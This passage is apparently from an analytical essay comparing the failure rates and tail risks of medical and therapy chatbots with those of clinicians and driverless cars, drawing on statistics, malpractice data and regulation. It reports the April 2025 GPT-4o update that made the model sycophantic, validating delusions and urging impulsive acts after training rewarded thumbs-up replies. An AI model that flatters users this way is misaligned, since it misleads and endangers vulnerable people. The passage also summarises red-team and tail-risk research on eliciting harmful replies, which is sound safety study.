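A similar comparison in medicine would start with visits as the measure of exposure. A chatbot user might have five conversations about the same cough, so researchers would need to group conversations about one problem into a single episode, and do the same with repeat visits to a doctor. They would also have to leave out people who were asking for a friend or doing homework. The figures OpenAI and Anthropic have published don't allow researchers to make these adjustments.

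Severity of illness would take the place of road type. Suppose that clinicians fail with 1% of mild cases and 10% of severe ones, and that half of their patients are severely ill. Their overall failure rate is 5.5%. A chatbot fails in 2.5% of cases and therefore looks more than twice as safe. But if only 10% of its users are severely ill, the clinicians' rate should be reweighted to match them:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

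The chatbot's failure rate is then about a third *higher* than the clinicians' would be with the same users. Waymo uses the same calculation for city districts, where a car's location is easy to record. The calculation is harder for patients because a chatbot receives only the information users choose to type. Both services would have to give people the same short questionnaire at the start, covering their symptoms, age and existing illnesses.

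Even in a matched comparison, people who choose a chatbot may differ from those who see a doctor in ways that no questionnaire captures. Some can't afford a doctor, and others don't think they are ill enough to need one. Random assignment would solve this. For example, researchers could randomly assign people on a clinic's waiting list, offering half a chatbot and the other half an early appointment. Anyone who got worse would have a way to see a doctor quickly.

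Both groups would also need the same follow-up. Agweyu and colleagues lost touch with fewer than 1% of their patients over 14 days, while in the earlier study of AI Consult only 39% of patients answered the follow-up calls. If a clinic tracked the outcomes of 99% of its patients and a chatbot company tracked those of 39% of its users, the clinic would appear to have 2.5 times as many failures even if the two were equally safe. Hospital and death records would help because they don't depend on whether a patient answers the phone. They would also provide a common threshold for counting failures, as airbag deployment does for crashes.

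Researchers should count every bad outcome, whoever was to blame. If a chatbot tells a user to see a doctor and the user doesn't go, that should count, just as it should when a patient ignores the same advice from a nurse. A service whose good advice people tend to ignore is less useful than one that persuades them, and leaving out these cases would hide the difference.

| What the comparison needs | Driverless cars | Clinics | Consumer chatbots |
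|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Waymo publishes its miles by city | Visit counts | Companies hold the conversations but have not published episodes of care |
| Similar cases | Matched by place and road type | Diagnoses and test results in records | Only what users type |
| Reports of failures | Required by federal order | Incomplete, but records allow an audit | No equivalent requirement |
| Follow-up | Police and company crash reports | Calls and hospital records | Usually none after the user stops writing |

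Follow-up is probably the most serious gap for chatbots. A company could count episodes and add a questionnaire on its own, but it would need a user's consent and access to medical records to find out whether the user later went to hospital.

Researchers could start with a smaller study based on the one in Nigeria. A chatbot and a health worker would each question the same patient separately and write a plan. A physician would then examine and treat the patient, and judge both plans without knowing who wrote them. The chatbot would have to ask its own questions, because if it worked from the health worker's notes, it would benefit from the health worker's questions. A few hundred patients would be enough to compare common errors on equal terms. The physician would decide on the treatment, so neither the chatbot's mistakes nor the health worker's would reach the patient.

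## Average risk and tail risk

A trial with a few hundred patients can compare how often a doctor and a chatbot make common mistakes, but it is too small to compare how often they cause rare disasters. Two providers can have the same average risk and still differ greatly in how much harm they do in their worst year.

Suppose two services each treat a million people a year. One seriously harms about 100 people every year. The other harms nobody in 99 years out of 100, and 10,000 people in the remaining year. Both have an average risk of 1 in 10,000, so a patient has no reason to prefer either, but a health system would have to prepare very differently for them. The second service has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of a perfect record in its first decade.

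### How few doctors account for the harm

In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (2016), David Studdert and colleagues examined 66,426 paid claims against 54,099 American doctors from 2005 to 2014. About 1% of all doctors accounted for 32% of the claims. Almost a third of the claims concerned patients who had died, according to Stanford Law School's *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims* (2016).

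The 32% is less striking than it sounds, because most doctors had no paid claims and the 1% are those with two or more. If the same number of claims had fallen at random on about 900,000 doctors, those with two or more would still have accounted for about 7% of the total. The real concentration is therefore between four and five times what chance would produce.

Specialty explains only part of the rest. Neurosurgeons had four times the risk of a further claim that psychiatrists had, but Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, found that past claims also predicted future ones within both high-risk and lower-risk specialties. Illinois doctors with one paid claim were three to four times as likely as those with none to have a paid claim in the next five years. Some of these doctors may have treated more patients than their colleagues,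 but the claims data don't include patient numbers.

Hyman and colleagues also followed doctors nationally, which makes it possible to check how useful an earlier record is for preventing later harm:

| Paid claims in 2009-2013 | Doctors | Share with a claim in 2014-2018 | Share of all doctors with a claim in 2014-2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 841,961 | 3.3% | 83% |
| One | 34,512 | 12.4% | 13% |
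| Two | 4,189 | 22.4% | 3% |
| Three or more | 1,214 | 37.0% | 1% |

Doctors with three or more claims were 11 times as likely to have a new claim as doctors with none. But if boards had removed every doctor who had two or more claims at the end of 2013, they would have removed only 4% of the doctors who had a claim in the next five years. The concentration that Studdert and colleagues found is partly a product of hindsight, because they identified the 1% after the claims had occurred.

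The most extreme known case is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor. A public inquiry concluded in 2002 that he had killed 215 patients between 1975 and 1998, and it suspected him of killing 45 more. If British family doctors held 200 million consultations a year in that period, the 215 murders added about one death per 21 million consultations to the profession's average risk, too little to make a noticeable difference in a comparison of averages. Even so, Shipman could harm only the patients he saw, one at a time.

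### One update and 500 million users

When many people rely on the same AI system, one fault can affect all of them at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The best-documented example in a chatbot is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, by OpenAI's count.

The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

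OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see a problem, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most of the exposure therefore lasted less than a week.

The update had passed OpenAI's checks. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model in training for replies that users had given a thumbs-up. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

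Nobody knows how many people the update harmed. At a hypothetical rate of one in a million weekly users, it would have seriously harmed 500 people. That rate is far too low for a survey to detect, but the total is more than twice the number of patients Shipman is known to have killed.

Research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers use the same model, covers this problem more generally. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a shared model's errors become perfectly correlated across the institutions that use it. This describes software that screens job applications and gives the same applicant the same score every time. A chatbot's replies vary with the conversation and partly at random, so its failures are far from perfectly correlated.

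Asking a second chatbot may help less than asking a second doctor. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes evidence that systems built on shared components tend to fail the same people. If two advisers each miss a diagnosis in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both miss it in 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, both miss it in 5.5%.

Human professionals also have common-mode failures, because they learn from the same textbooks and prescribe the same drugs. Around 1960, doctors in dozens of countries gave pregnant women thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Most of these doctors were competent by the standards of the time. Treating clinicians' failures as independent therefore understates their tail risk, although clinicians disagree with one another more than copies of one AI model do.

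### How correlation changes the worst case

Suppose that *N* people use a service, each has a probability *p* of suffering a failure, and *r* is the correlation between any two people's outcomes. The expected number of failures is *Np*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the total can range around that number, is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

The part before the square brackets is the variance when failures are independent. The rest comes from pairs of users who tend to fail together. With a million users there are about 500 billion pairs, so even a tiny correlation has a large effect. For *N* = 1,000,000 and *p* = 1 in 10,000, the expected number of failures is always 100, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) changes enormously:

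| Correlation between users | Standard deviation of total failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.00001 | 33 |
| 0.0001 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 316 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

With independent failures, nearly every year brings between 80 and 120 failures. If the standard deviation is 316, the yearly totals must be spread unevenly around the average of 100, because they can't fall below zero. One service that fits has no failures in ten years out of 11 and 1,100 in the other. Another has about 90 failures in an ordinary year and, once in 1,000 years, about 10,000 more. The two services have the same average and almost exactly the same correlation, but the second's worst year is about nine times as bad. The formula shows that correlation matters, but it can't describe the worst case by itself.

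The same formula shows why many separate clinicians are less prone to mass failures. Suppose 1,000 clinicians each treat 1,000 of the million people, and only patients of the same clinician have correlated outcomes. Each patient then shares a clinician with 999 others, so 999 replaces *N* − 1 in the brackets. At a correlation of 0.001, the standard deviation is 14 instead of 316. It would reach 316 only if the correlation between patients of the same clinician were 1, meaning every clinician harmed either all of their patients or none.

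AI companies could estimate the correlation from their own data. If a model's underlying failure rate averages *p* and has a standard deviation of *s* from one week to the next, then

r = s² ÷ [p(1 − p)].

If a failure rate averages 1 in 10,000 and typically varies by the same amount, *r* is about 0.0001 and the standard deviation is about 100 failures. But an estimate from a year without major faults will be too low, because it leaves out any that have yet to happen.

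### What a clean test result can prove

The obvious way to look for rare failures is to run many tests and hope that none appears. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n.

The rule of three says that if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. This gave the 0.5% limit for the 600 conversations with Ash. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number as 299,572.

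Most safety tests are far smaller. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A run with no failures shows only that the model's failure rate is probably below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would get that result 59% of the time. Kaur doesn't dismiss such tests, because 520 prompts are plenty to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, which can make some seem more common than they are. Similarly, a system with only 600 clean trials may have a failure rate far below its upper limit of 0.5%. A developer would make the AI look worse than it is by reporting that limit as the failure rate, and better than it is by reporting zero.

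A clean result can be weaker evidence than the rule implies, for example when the test misses some failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. If an automated judge misses half of all failures, the tester needs 600,000 apparently clean trials instead of 300,000.

Trials on similar prompts also provide less information than independent trials, as with the variants of each NOHARM case. With ten versions of each prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 300,000 trials provide only as much information as about 158,000 independent ones. The correction has the same form as the term in square brackets in the formula for total harm. The prompts also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar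 to each other as to the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary use, and the test sets may be closer to what people write when they are trying to misuse a model.

Adding a second safeguard doesn't remove the need for testing. Suppose a chatbot harms a user only if the model gives a bad reply and a separate filter fails to stop it, and each passes 1,000 tests without a failure. Multiplying their two limits of 3 in 1,000 gives a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, but this is valid only if the two fail independently, and an unusual message can make both fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a more cautious method that adds the numbers of tests together, which here gives a limit of 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. The method works because the two parts can't fail together more often than either one fails.

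Common-mode failures are a further difficulty because all 300,000 trials use one version of the model, so they provide little evidence about whether the next update will be faulty. For that question, each update is a single trial. A company that had released 20 updates without a serious fault could say with 95% confidence only that the risk per update was below about 14%. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At that pace, 20 updates would take about four years.

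### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. Many rely on the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to several openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

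Angell and colleagues could estimate failure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 using 500 samples instead of 10,000. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sampled replies from the altered version, and then corrected for the change. If the altered version gives a particular harmful reply 100 times as often as the original would, that reply counts as one hundredth of a failure.

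The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial chatbots. Each estimate also applies to a particular wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, though they could use their estimates for a whole set of prompts to predict the average and worst risk on new ones.

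In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the risk of harmful replies across far more prompts than they had tested. They measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful reply, then used the ten riskiest prompts to see how the risk rose from, say, the worst 1% of prompts to the worst 0.1%. On a suitable scale, the points fall close to a straight line, which can be extended to predict the risk of the worst prompt in a far larger set.

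When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a model needs more work before release, but much too rough for comparing a chatbot with doctors who might be twice or half as safe. Their forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful reply across a whole deployment were less accurate, with a typical error of about 20-fold even when they started from 1,000 prompts.

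The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set, while popular chatbots receive billions of messages. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, but real users may change what they ask as a model improves, and people who want to misuse it will adapt to its defences.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the possible replies to one prompt and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The total is a proven minimum for that prompt's failure rate. This minimum can show that a model is too dangerous, but never that it is safe enough, because the search may have missed harmful replies. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for finding typical examples of rare behaviour and found none that was both efficient and faithful to what the model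 would do.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers replayed earlier ChatGPT conversations with a new model and counted the bad replies. They looked at the kinds of misbehaviour whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 when GPT-5.4 came out. The simulation had correctly forecast whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of these cases, compared with 54% for a set of challenging prompts. OpenAI can also check its predictions against real conversations after release, which makes them more convincing than forecasts that nobody can test.

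Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is much easier than predicting its size, though. The rule of three still applies to simulated conversations, so finding a failure that occurs once in ten million of them could require replaying 30 million. Somebody also has to recognise the failure. Replaying conversations with the sycophantic GPT-4o would have produced plenty of flattering replies, but a grader that checked only for dangerous information would have passed them.

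### Whether large accidents should count for more

If two services have the same expected harm, the one with the larger possible disaster isn't obviously worse. The case for judging by expected harm alone is that each victim's injury matters equally, however many others suffer the same one. Suppose that one service kills 100 people every year and another has a 1% chance each year of killing 9,000, which averages 90 deaths a year. A government that rejected the second service out of fear of the disaster would be accepting an average of ten extra deaths a year.

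Regulators of chemical plants and other dangerous sites often set separate limits for accidents with many deaths. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the risk of a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. An accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The same document limits an individual worker's risk of death to 1 in 1,000 per year, so 100 workers at that limit would have an average of 0.1 deaths a year. HSE can therefore tolerate ten times as many expected deaths when they happen one at a time.

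Many regulators draw limits on accident risk as a line on a graph of how often accidents may kill at least a given number of people. A shallow line requires accidents that kill 100 or more to be ten times rarer than those that kill ten or more, while a steeper one requires them to be 100 times rarer. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* explains that a steep line reflects an aversion to accidents with many deaths, and notes that the limits vary widely between regulators. Such variation among regulators with similar evidence suggests that the extra weight given to these accidents is a political choice.

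HSE itself applies the idea cautiously. *COMAH Safety Reports*, its guidance for sites where major accidents could happen, quotes a policy that decisions about whether a safety measure is worth its cost should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* states that HSE does not force companies to reduce risks on this ground alone.

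Disasters deserve some extra weight because they can overwhelm hospitals, so that people die who would have survived a smaller accident. They can also destroy trust in a useful service. If a scandal involving one chatbot led people to abandon all chatbots, including people who have no other source of help, the later harm could exceed the original harm. An estimate of expected harm should include these effects where possible, and adding a separate penalty for them would then count them twice.

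Tail risk is harder to estimate than average risk. Common failures leave enough data to estimate their rate, but estimates of rare disasters depend on assumptions that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. No chemical plant can prove from its own record that a disaster happens less than once in 5,000 years, because the rule of three would require 15,000 disaster-free years. Engineers instead estimate the risk from the failure rates of valves, alarms and other parts that they can test separately. Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts in the same way, so an estimate of its tail risk deserves less trust than one for a chemical plant.

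Some reasons for fearing large accidents apply less to chatbots. For example, a thousand users harmed in a thousand different towns would not overwhelm any one hospital. But those harms may look unrelated for months, whereas people notice an explosion at once. A limit on mass harm from AI would therefore need to count everyone harmed by the same fault, wherever and whenever the harm occurred.

### Whether faster fixes make up for shared faults

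Defenders of AI can reply that a company can fix a model's fault for everyone at once, while a dangerous clinician may go on practising for years. The claim about clinicians is well supported. Freeman Spogli Institute's *Physicians with multiple malpractice claims are more likely to stop practicing* reports that more than 90% of doctors with five or more paid claims continued to practise, and many such doctors have never faced board discipline. Doctors with many claims were no more likely than others to move elsewhere, but many went into practice alone, where presumably fewer colleagues could watch them.

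Hospitals can make this worse. Studdert warns that dismissing high-risk doctors may only make them "someone else's problem", and he prefers retraining and closer supervision. Reforms can also be very slow. OpenAI withdrew its faulty update in five days. In contrast, the Shipman inquiry recommended changes in 2003 to how doctors certify deaths, but independent medical examiners did not become a legal requirement across England and Wales until 2024.

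An invented example shows how much the speed of a fix matters. Suppose one clinician in 1,000 is dangerous and harms one patient in 100, while the others harm nobody. The profession's failure rate is then 1 in 100,000 visits. Suppose also that an otherwise harmless chatbot develops one fault a year, which harms users in 1 of every 10,000 conversations until the company fixes it.

| Time until the fault is fixed | Chatbot's failure rate over the year | Compared with the clinicians |
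|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1 in 730,000 | About 7 times safer |
| 36.5 days | 1 in 100,000 | Equal |
| 365 days | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times more dangerous |

So a quick fix can make the chatbot safer on average even though its fault reaches everyone. But if it has 100 million conversations a day, the five-day fault still harms 50,000 people. One of the dangerous clinicians, with 1,000 visits a year, would harm 200 people over a 20-year career. The chatbot's average risk is lower, but its fault harms far more people at once, so quick fixes resolve only the objection about average risk.

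The reply also assumes that somebody notices the fault quickly. GPT-4o's flattery was so obvious that users soon complained about it publicly. A model that slightly understated the danger of chest pain would attract much less attention, because few patients could tell that the advice was wrong. The company must also want to fix the fault, which is less likely when users like it. Before the release, users had rated the sycophantic model favorably, and a company that relied only on user ratings might have kept it.

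A fix can also be incomplete or cause new problems. OpenAI took a day to complete the full withdrawal, partly to avoid introducing new problems, and the earlier GPT-4o it restored had weaknesses of its own. No company can fix every copy of a model that anyone can download, such as those Angell and colleagues tested. The developer can publish a better version, but people may keep using the old one, much as a clinician may keep using an outdated treatment.

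Companies can limit the damage by giving each update to a small share of users first. If only 1% of users had received the faulty version in the example, it would have harmed 500 people in five days instead of 50,000. This works only if the company measures the right thing during the trial. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on a small group first, and released it to everyone partly because that group liked it.

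## Which human standard AI should meet

Even if evaluators knew an AI's average risk and tail risk exactly, they would still have to decide whether those risks were low enough. In surveys, people generally want AI to fail less often than humans do. Some of their reasons are good, but others depend on mistaken ideas about how well humans perform.

### What people accept from AI and from humans

When a Copenhagen hospital began using an AI system to diagnose knee osteoarthritis, the system misread the first patient's X-ray. The team that had introduced it wondered how many mistakes they should accept. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) describe asking radiology staff at a morning conference how often human readers may make mistakes on such X-rays, and then how often AI may. The 44 people whose answers they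 analysed accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

In earlier research, human readers differed from experts on 10% to 14% of knee X-rays, and this AI had an error rate of 13%. The staff were therefore willing to accept roughly the existing error rate from humans, but wanted the AI's error rate to be about half what it was.

The survey was small, and everyone answered the question about humans first. Lenskjold and colleagues also excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted errors from humans in 30% of cases and from AI in 80%. Including that person would shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3 and probably make it statistically insignificant.

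A Swedish survey used a better sample. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, wrote to 500 randomly chosen physicians and 500 other adults, of whom 45% and 31% replied. The questionnaire described three medical tasks and how well humans performed them, then asked how many mistakes an AI should be allowed to make. One task was deciding which patients with chest pain to refer:

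| Chest pain | Nurse's actual errors | Most that physicians would allow an AI | Most that the public would allow an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, per 100 emergencies | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Referred needlessly, per 100 other patients | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Meeting both limits is much harder than meeting one. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson says that an AI could easily avoid missing any serious disease by saying that everyone is sick. It is also impossible to verify that an AI meets the public's limit of zero. If an AI missed none of 300 emergencies, we could conclude by the rule of three only that it probably misses fewer than 1%.

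These answers don't prove a double standard, because the questions were only about what to allow an AI. Someone who would let an AI miss five emergencies might also think 16 is too many for a nurse to miss. The Danish survey is weaker in most ways, but it covered both AI and humans.

Some professionals expect even more of AI. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said that an AI for diagnostic support must match the error rate of the best-performing dermatologist, a standard that almost every dermatologist would fail to meet.

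### Telling a higher standard from a bias

One way to tell a considered standard from a bias is to ask whether people would still hold it if they had the facts right. Research on self-driving cars by Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan suggests that many would not. Bonnefon reports in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that the three researchers asked roughly 1,000 Americans how many accidents would be avoided if everyone drove the way the respondent did. Of those surveyed, 93% thought they were at least 10% safer than the average driver, and most thought accidents would fall by two-thirds or more.

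Most drivers can be safer than average, because a few bad drivers can raise the average accident rate. If 10% of drivers caused 70% of accidents, the other 90% would on average have an accident rate two-thirds below the mean. But the researchers also asked another group to rank themselves against other drivers, and most put themselves ahead of 75% of drivers, which can be true of at most a quarter of them.

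This overconfidence affects what people demand from the cars. Those who thought they were 10% safer than average were satisfied with a car that was also 10% safer, while those who thought they were 70% to 95% safer wanted one that would eliminate around 90% of accidents. *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018) reports a similarly high demand in an earlier study of public views.

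An excellent driver can rationally hold a self-driving car to a strict standard, since a car only slightly better than the average driver would put them at greater risk. The same is true of a patient who has an excellent doctor and is considering a chatbot. But a regulator decides for everyone, including people with bad doctors, so it can't simply adopt the standard that suits patients with excellent ones.

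Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that people forgive human colleagues more easily because they know and like them. That is understandable, but it makes no difference to a misdiagnosed patient. Their better reason for being stricter with AI is that approved medical AI is usually "locked", so it gives the same answer to the same X-ray on its hundredth day as on its first, while a new colleague can learn from mistakes.

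### Scale, accountability and hidden errors

If an AI takes over visits from clinicians one for one and fails equally often, the expected number of failures stays the same, however many visits there are. This weakens the common argument that AI needs a stricter standard because so many people use it. Scale still increases tail risk, because one fault can reach every user. It can also increase total harm when a new service leads people to do more of something. In one of Bonnefon's examples, human drivers cover a billion miles a year and kill seven people, while self-driving cars would kill five over the same distance. If people then drive twice as much, deaths rise to ten even though each mile is safer.

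Chatbots could have the same effect, since people can ask them about problems they would never take to a doctor. Many of the extra conversations will be useful, so more failures in total wouldn't show that chatbots do more harm than good. A stronger argument from scale is that a company can improve a model for all its users at once, so it is reasonable to expect more from the company than from a health system.

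The second argument concerns accountability. Brown University's *New study* (2025) describes research led by Zainab Iftikhar in which seven trained peer counsellors chatted with language models told to act as cognitive behavioural therapists. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed simulated chats based on real counselling conversations. The team identified 15 ethical risks, including reinforcing a user's false beliefs and responding badly to suicidal thoughts. Iftikhar says human therapists are also susceptible to these risks, but that they answer to governing boards and can be held liable for malpractice. For chatbots, she says, "there are no established regulatory frameworks."

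In practice, boards hold few clinicians to account. California's board takes only about four disciplinary actions per 100 complaints, and most victims of sexual misconduct never complain. Many of the Brown team's 15 risks are also much subtler. A board would presumably rarely discipline a therapist for agreeing too readily with patients or giving everyone the same advice.

Counting punishments understates what accountability achieves, though. Therapists must train and qualify before they are licensed, and the fear of losing that licence may restrain many who never face a complaint. Chatbot companies are also partly accountable, since families have sued OpenAI and chat logs can provide better evidence than most therapy sessions leave. The accountability gap Iftikhar describes is real, but smaller than it appears from the formal rules.

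Requiring AI to fail less often than human professionals is also an indirect remedy for weak accountability. It does not compensate the people a chatbot still harms. Making companies liable and inspecting their systems would address the problem directly. Until those measures are in place, a safety margin makes sense, because a company that expects few consequences may let its product get worse after it passes a test.

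The third argument is that users can't tell when a chatbot is wrong. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026), a report by a group of psychologists, warns that fluent writing is not evidence of sound advice, and that even a psychologist can't spot an omission without knowing what is missing. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. The report also cites a trial in which subtle errors still misled physicians trained to use AI critically. Patients will presumably be worse at catching such errors.

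But patients can't judge most of what their doctors tell them either, which is one reason states license doctors. So this argument supports independent testing of chatbots before release more than it supports requiring a lower failure rate than doctors have. The psychologists also argue that AI can't replace a therapist because it has nothing at stake in what happens to the patient. That objection applies to AI therapy at any failure rate.

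### The cost of waiting

If AI is already safer than humans, waiting for it to become safer still has a cost:

harm from a year's delay = occasions the AI would take over × (human failure rate − AI failure rate).

Suppose clinicians fail once per 1,000 visits, and an AI could take over 10 million of those visits a year. If the AI fails 0.9 times per 1,000, each year of delay in deploying it causes 1,000 extra failures, but if it fails 1.1 times, each year of delay prevents 1,000. The argument against delay is only as strong as the evidence that AI is safer. That evidence is strong for Waymo on the streets where it operates, but no trial has shown that chatbots fail less often than doctors or therapists.

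Bonnefon cites calculations that allowing self-driving cars as soon as they are safer than the average driver would save the most lives in the long run. But he notes that some of the people the cars kill might have survived if they had been driving themselves, and that news coverage of early crashes could turn the public against the technology. If a backlash delayed adoption by many years, a stricter standard at the start could save more lives overall. Bonnefon still thinks it is morally acceptable, and even imperative, to use self-driving cars to save lives.

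In medicine and psychotherapy, the case against a strict standard is strongest for people who would otherwise get no care. In NOHARM, doing nothing had more potential for severe harm than following even the worst AI system's advice. Iftikhar and her colleagues also believe AI could help people who can't afford a therapist or find one. Suppose that clinicians fail 5% of patients, an AI fails 10%, and 40% of people without care come to harm. If there are only enough clinicians for 60 of every 100 people, the results are:

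| Who provides care | People harmed or failed, per 100 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians for 60, nobody for 40 | 19 |
| AI for all 100 | 10 |
| Clinicians for 60, AI for 40 | 7 |

The AI fails twice as often as a clinician, but prohibiting it leaves more than twice as many people harmed as using it where there is no clinician. The table also shows the danger of accepting a lower standard, because failures rise from seven to ten if a health system replaces its clinicians with the AI. A fair rule might therefore accept a weaker AI where no clinician is available, provided that it does not displace existing clinicians.

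Shortages can also justify using AI alongside professionals. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether slightly lower accuracy would be acceptable if the AI left radiologists more time for difficult scans. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026) notes that even a modestly accurate AI can add value by saving resources and widening access. In both cases, the relevant failure rate is that of the whole service, which could fall even if the AI does one task worse than the person who used to do it.

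### The careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to draw up safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

"Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The Act therefore holds machines to the standard the law sets for people, which is stricter than average human driving. How much stricter depends on how many crashes involve careless or impaired drivers. If such drivers drove 5% of the miles and had 30% of the crashes, the crash rate for everyone else would be 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or 74% of the average. Even if careful drivers crashed at only half the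 average rate, Waymo's injury crash rate, at 82% below average, would still be 64% below theirs.

The government considered other standards. The Department for Transport describes three that the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, put forward:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

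Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The Act would allow a standard higher than careful and competent, but the department's draft principles of June 2026 do not set one. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, that it could conflict with a planned international regulation, and that it would delay the safety benefits.

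The draft also has no numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department doubts that early British deployments will produce enough data to test one, and local crash records are not always reliable. The department proposes to assess behaviour instead, for example whether a vehicle anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. It assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers, which may be wrong if the vehicles also make mistakes that no careful human would. The annual monitoring that the Act requires could reveal this, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

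No vehicle has had to meet the standard yet, because the government can't authorise one under the Act until Parliament approves the principles. According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the consultation on the draft was due to run until 9 September 2026, with a vote in Parliament to follow in 2027. Popa (2026) reported in September, in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, that the service still had a human driver. A separate permit scheme for driverless services opened in May, but the service did not use it.

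Some critics consider any standard based on human drivers too low. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* points to public transport, citing an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders. By that estimate, driverless cars with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would still be twice as deadly as public transport. The article also lists problems that crash counts leave out, such as driverless cars blocking emergency vehicles. Some respondents to the British government made a similar objection even to the "careful and competent" standard.

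The comparison with public transport is useful for a city deciding what to invest in, but less relevant to someone choosing between a driverless taxi and an ordinary one. A regulator can also set a low bar for permission at first and raise it as the technology improves.

An AI that causes less harm than humans on average can also be more dangerous to some groups. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls a net reduction in harm "only the starting point". Britain's draft principles partly address this with a rule that developers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. A similar rule for chatbots could prevent a company from using benefits to people with mild anxiety to justify harm to people with psychosis.

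### State laws on AI therapy

The Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots* compares chatbots with licensed therapists. A company can defend itself against certain legal claims if it has filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how the company tests, before release and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot "poses no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist poses to a patient. Companies have to meet this condition only if they want to use the defence.

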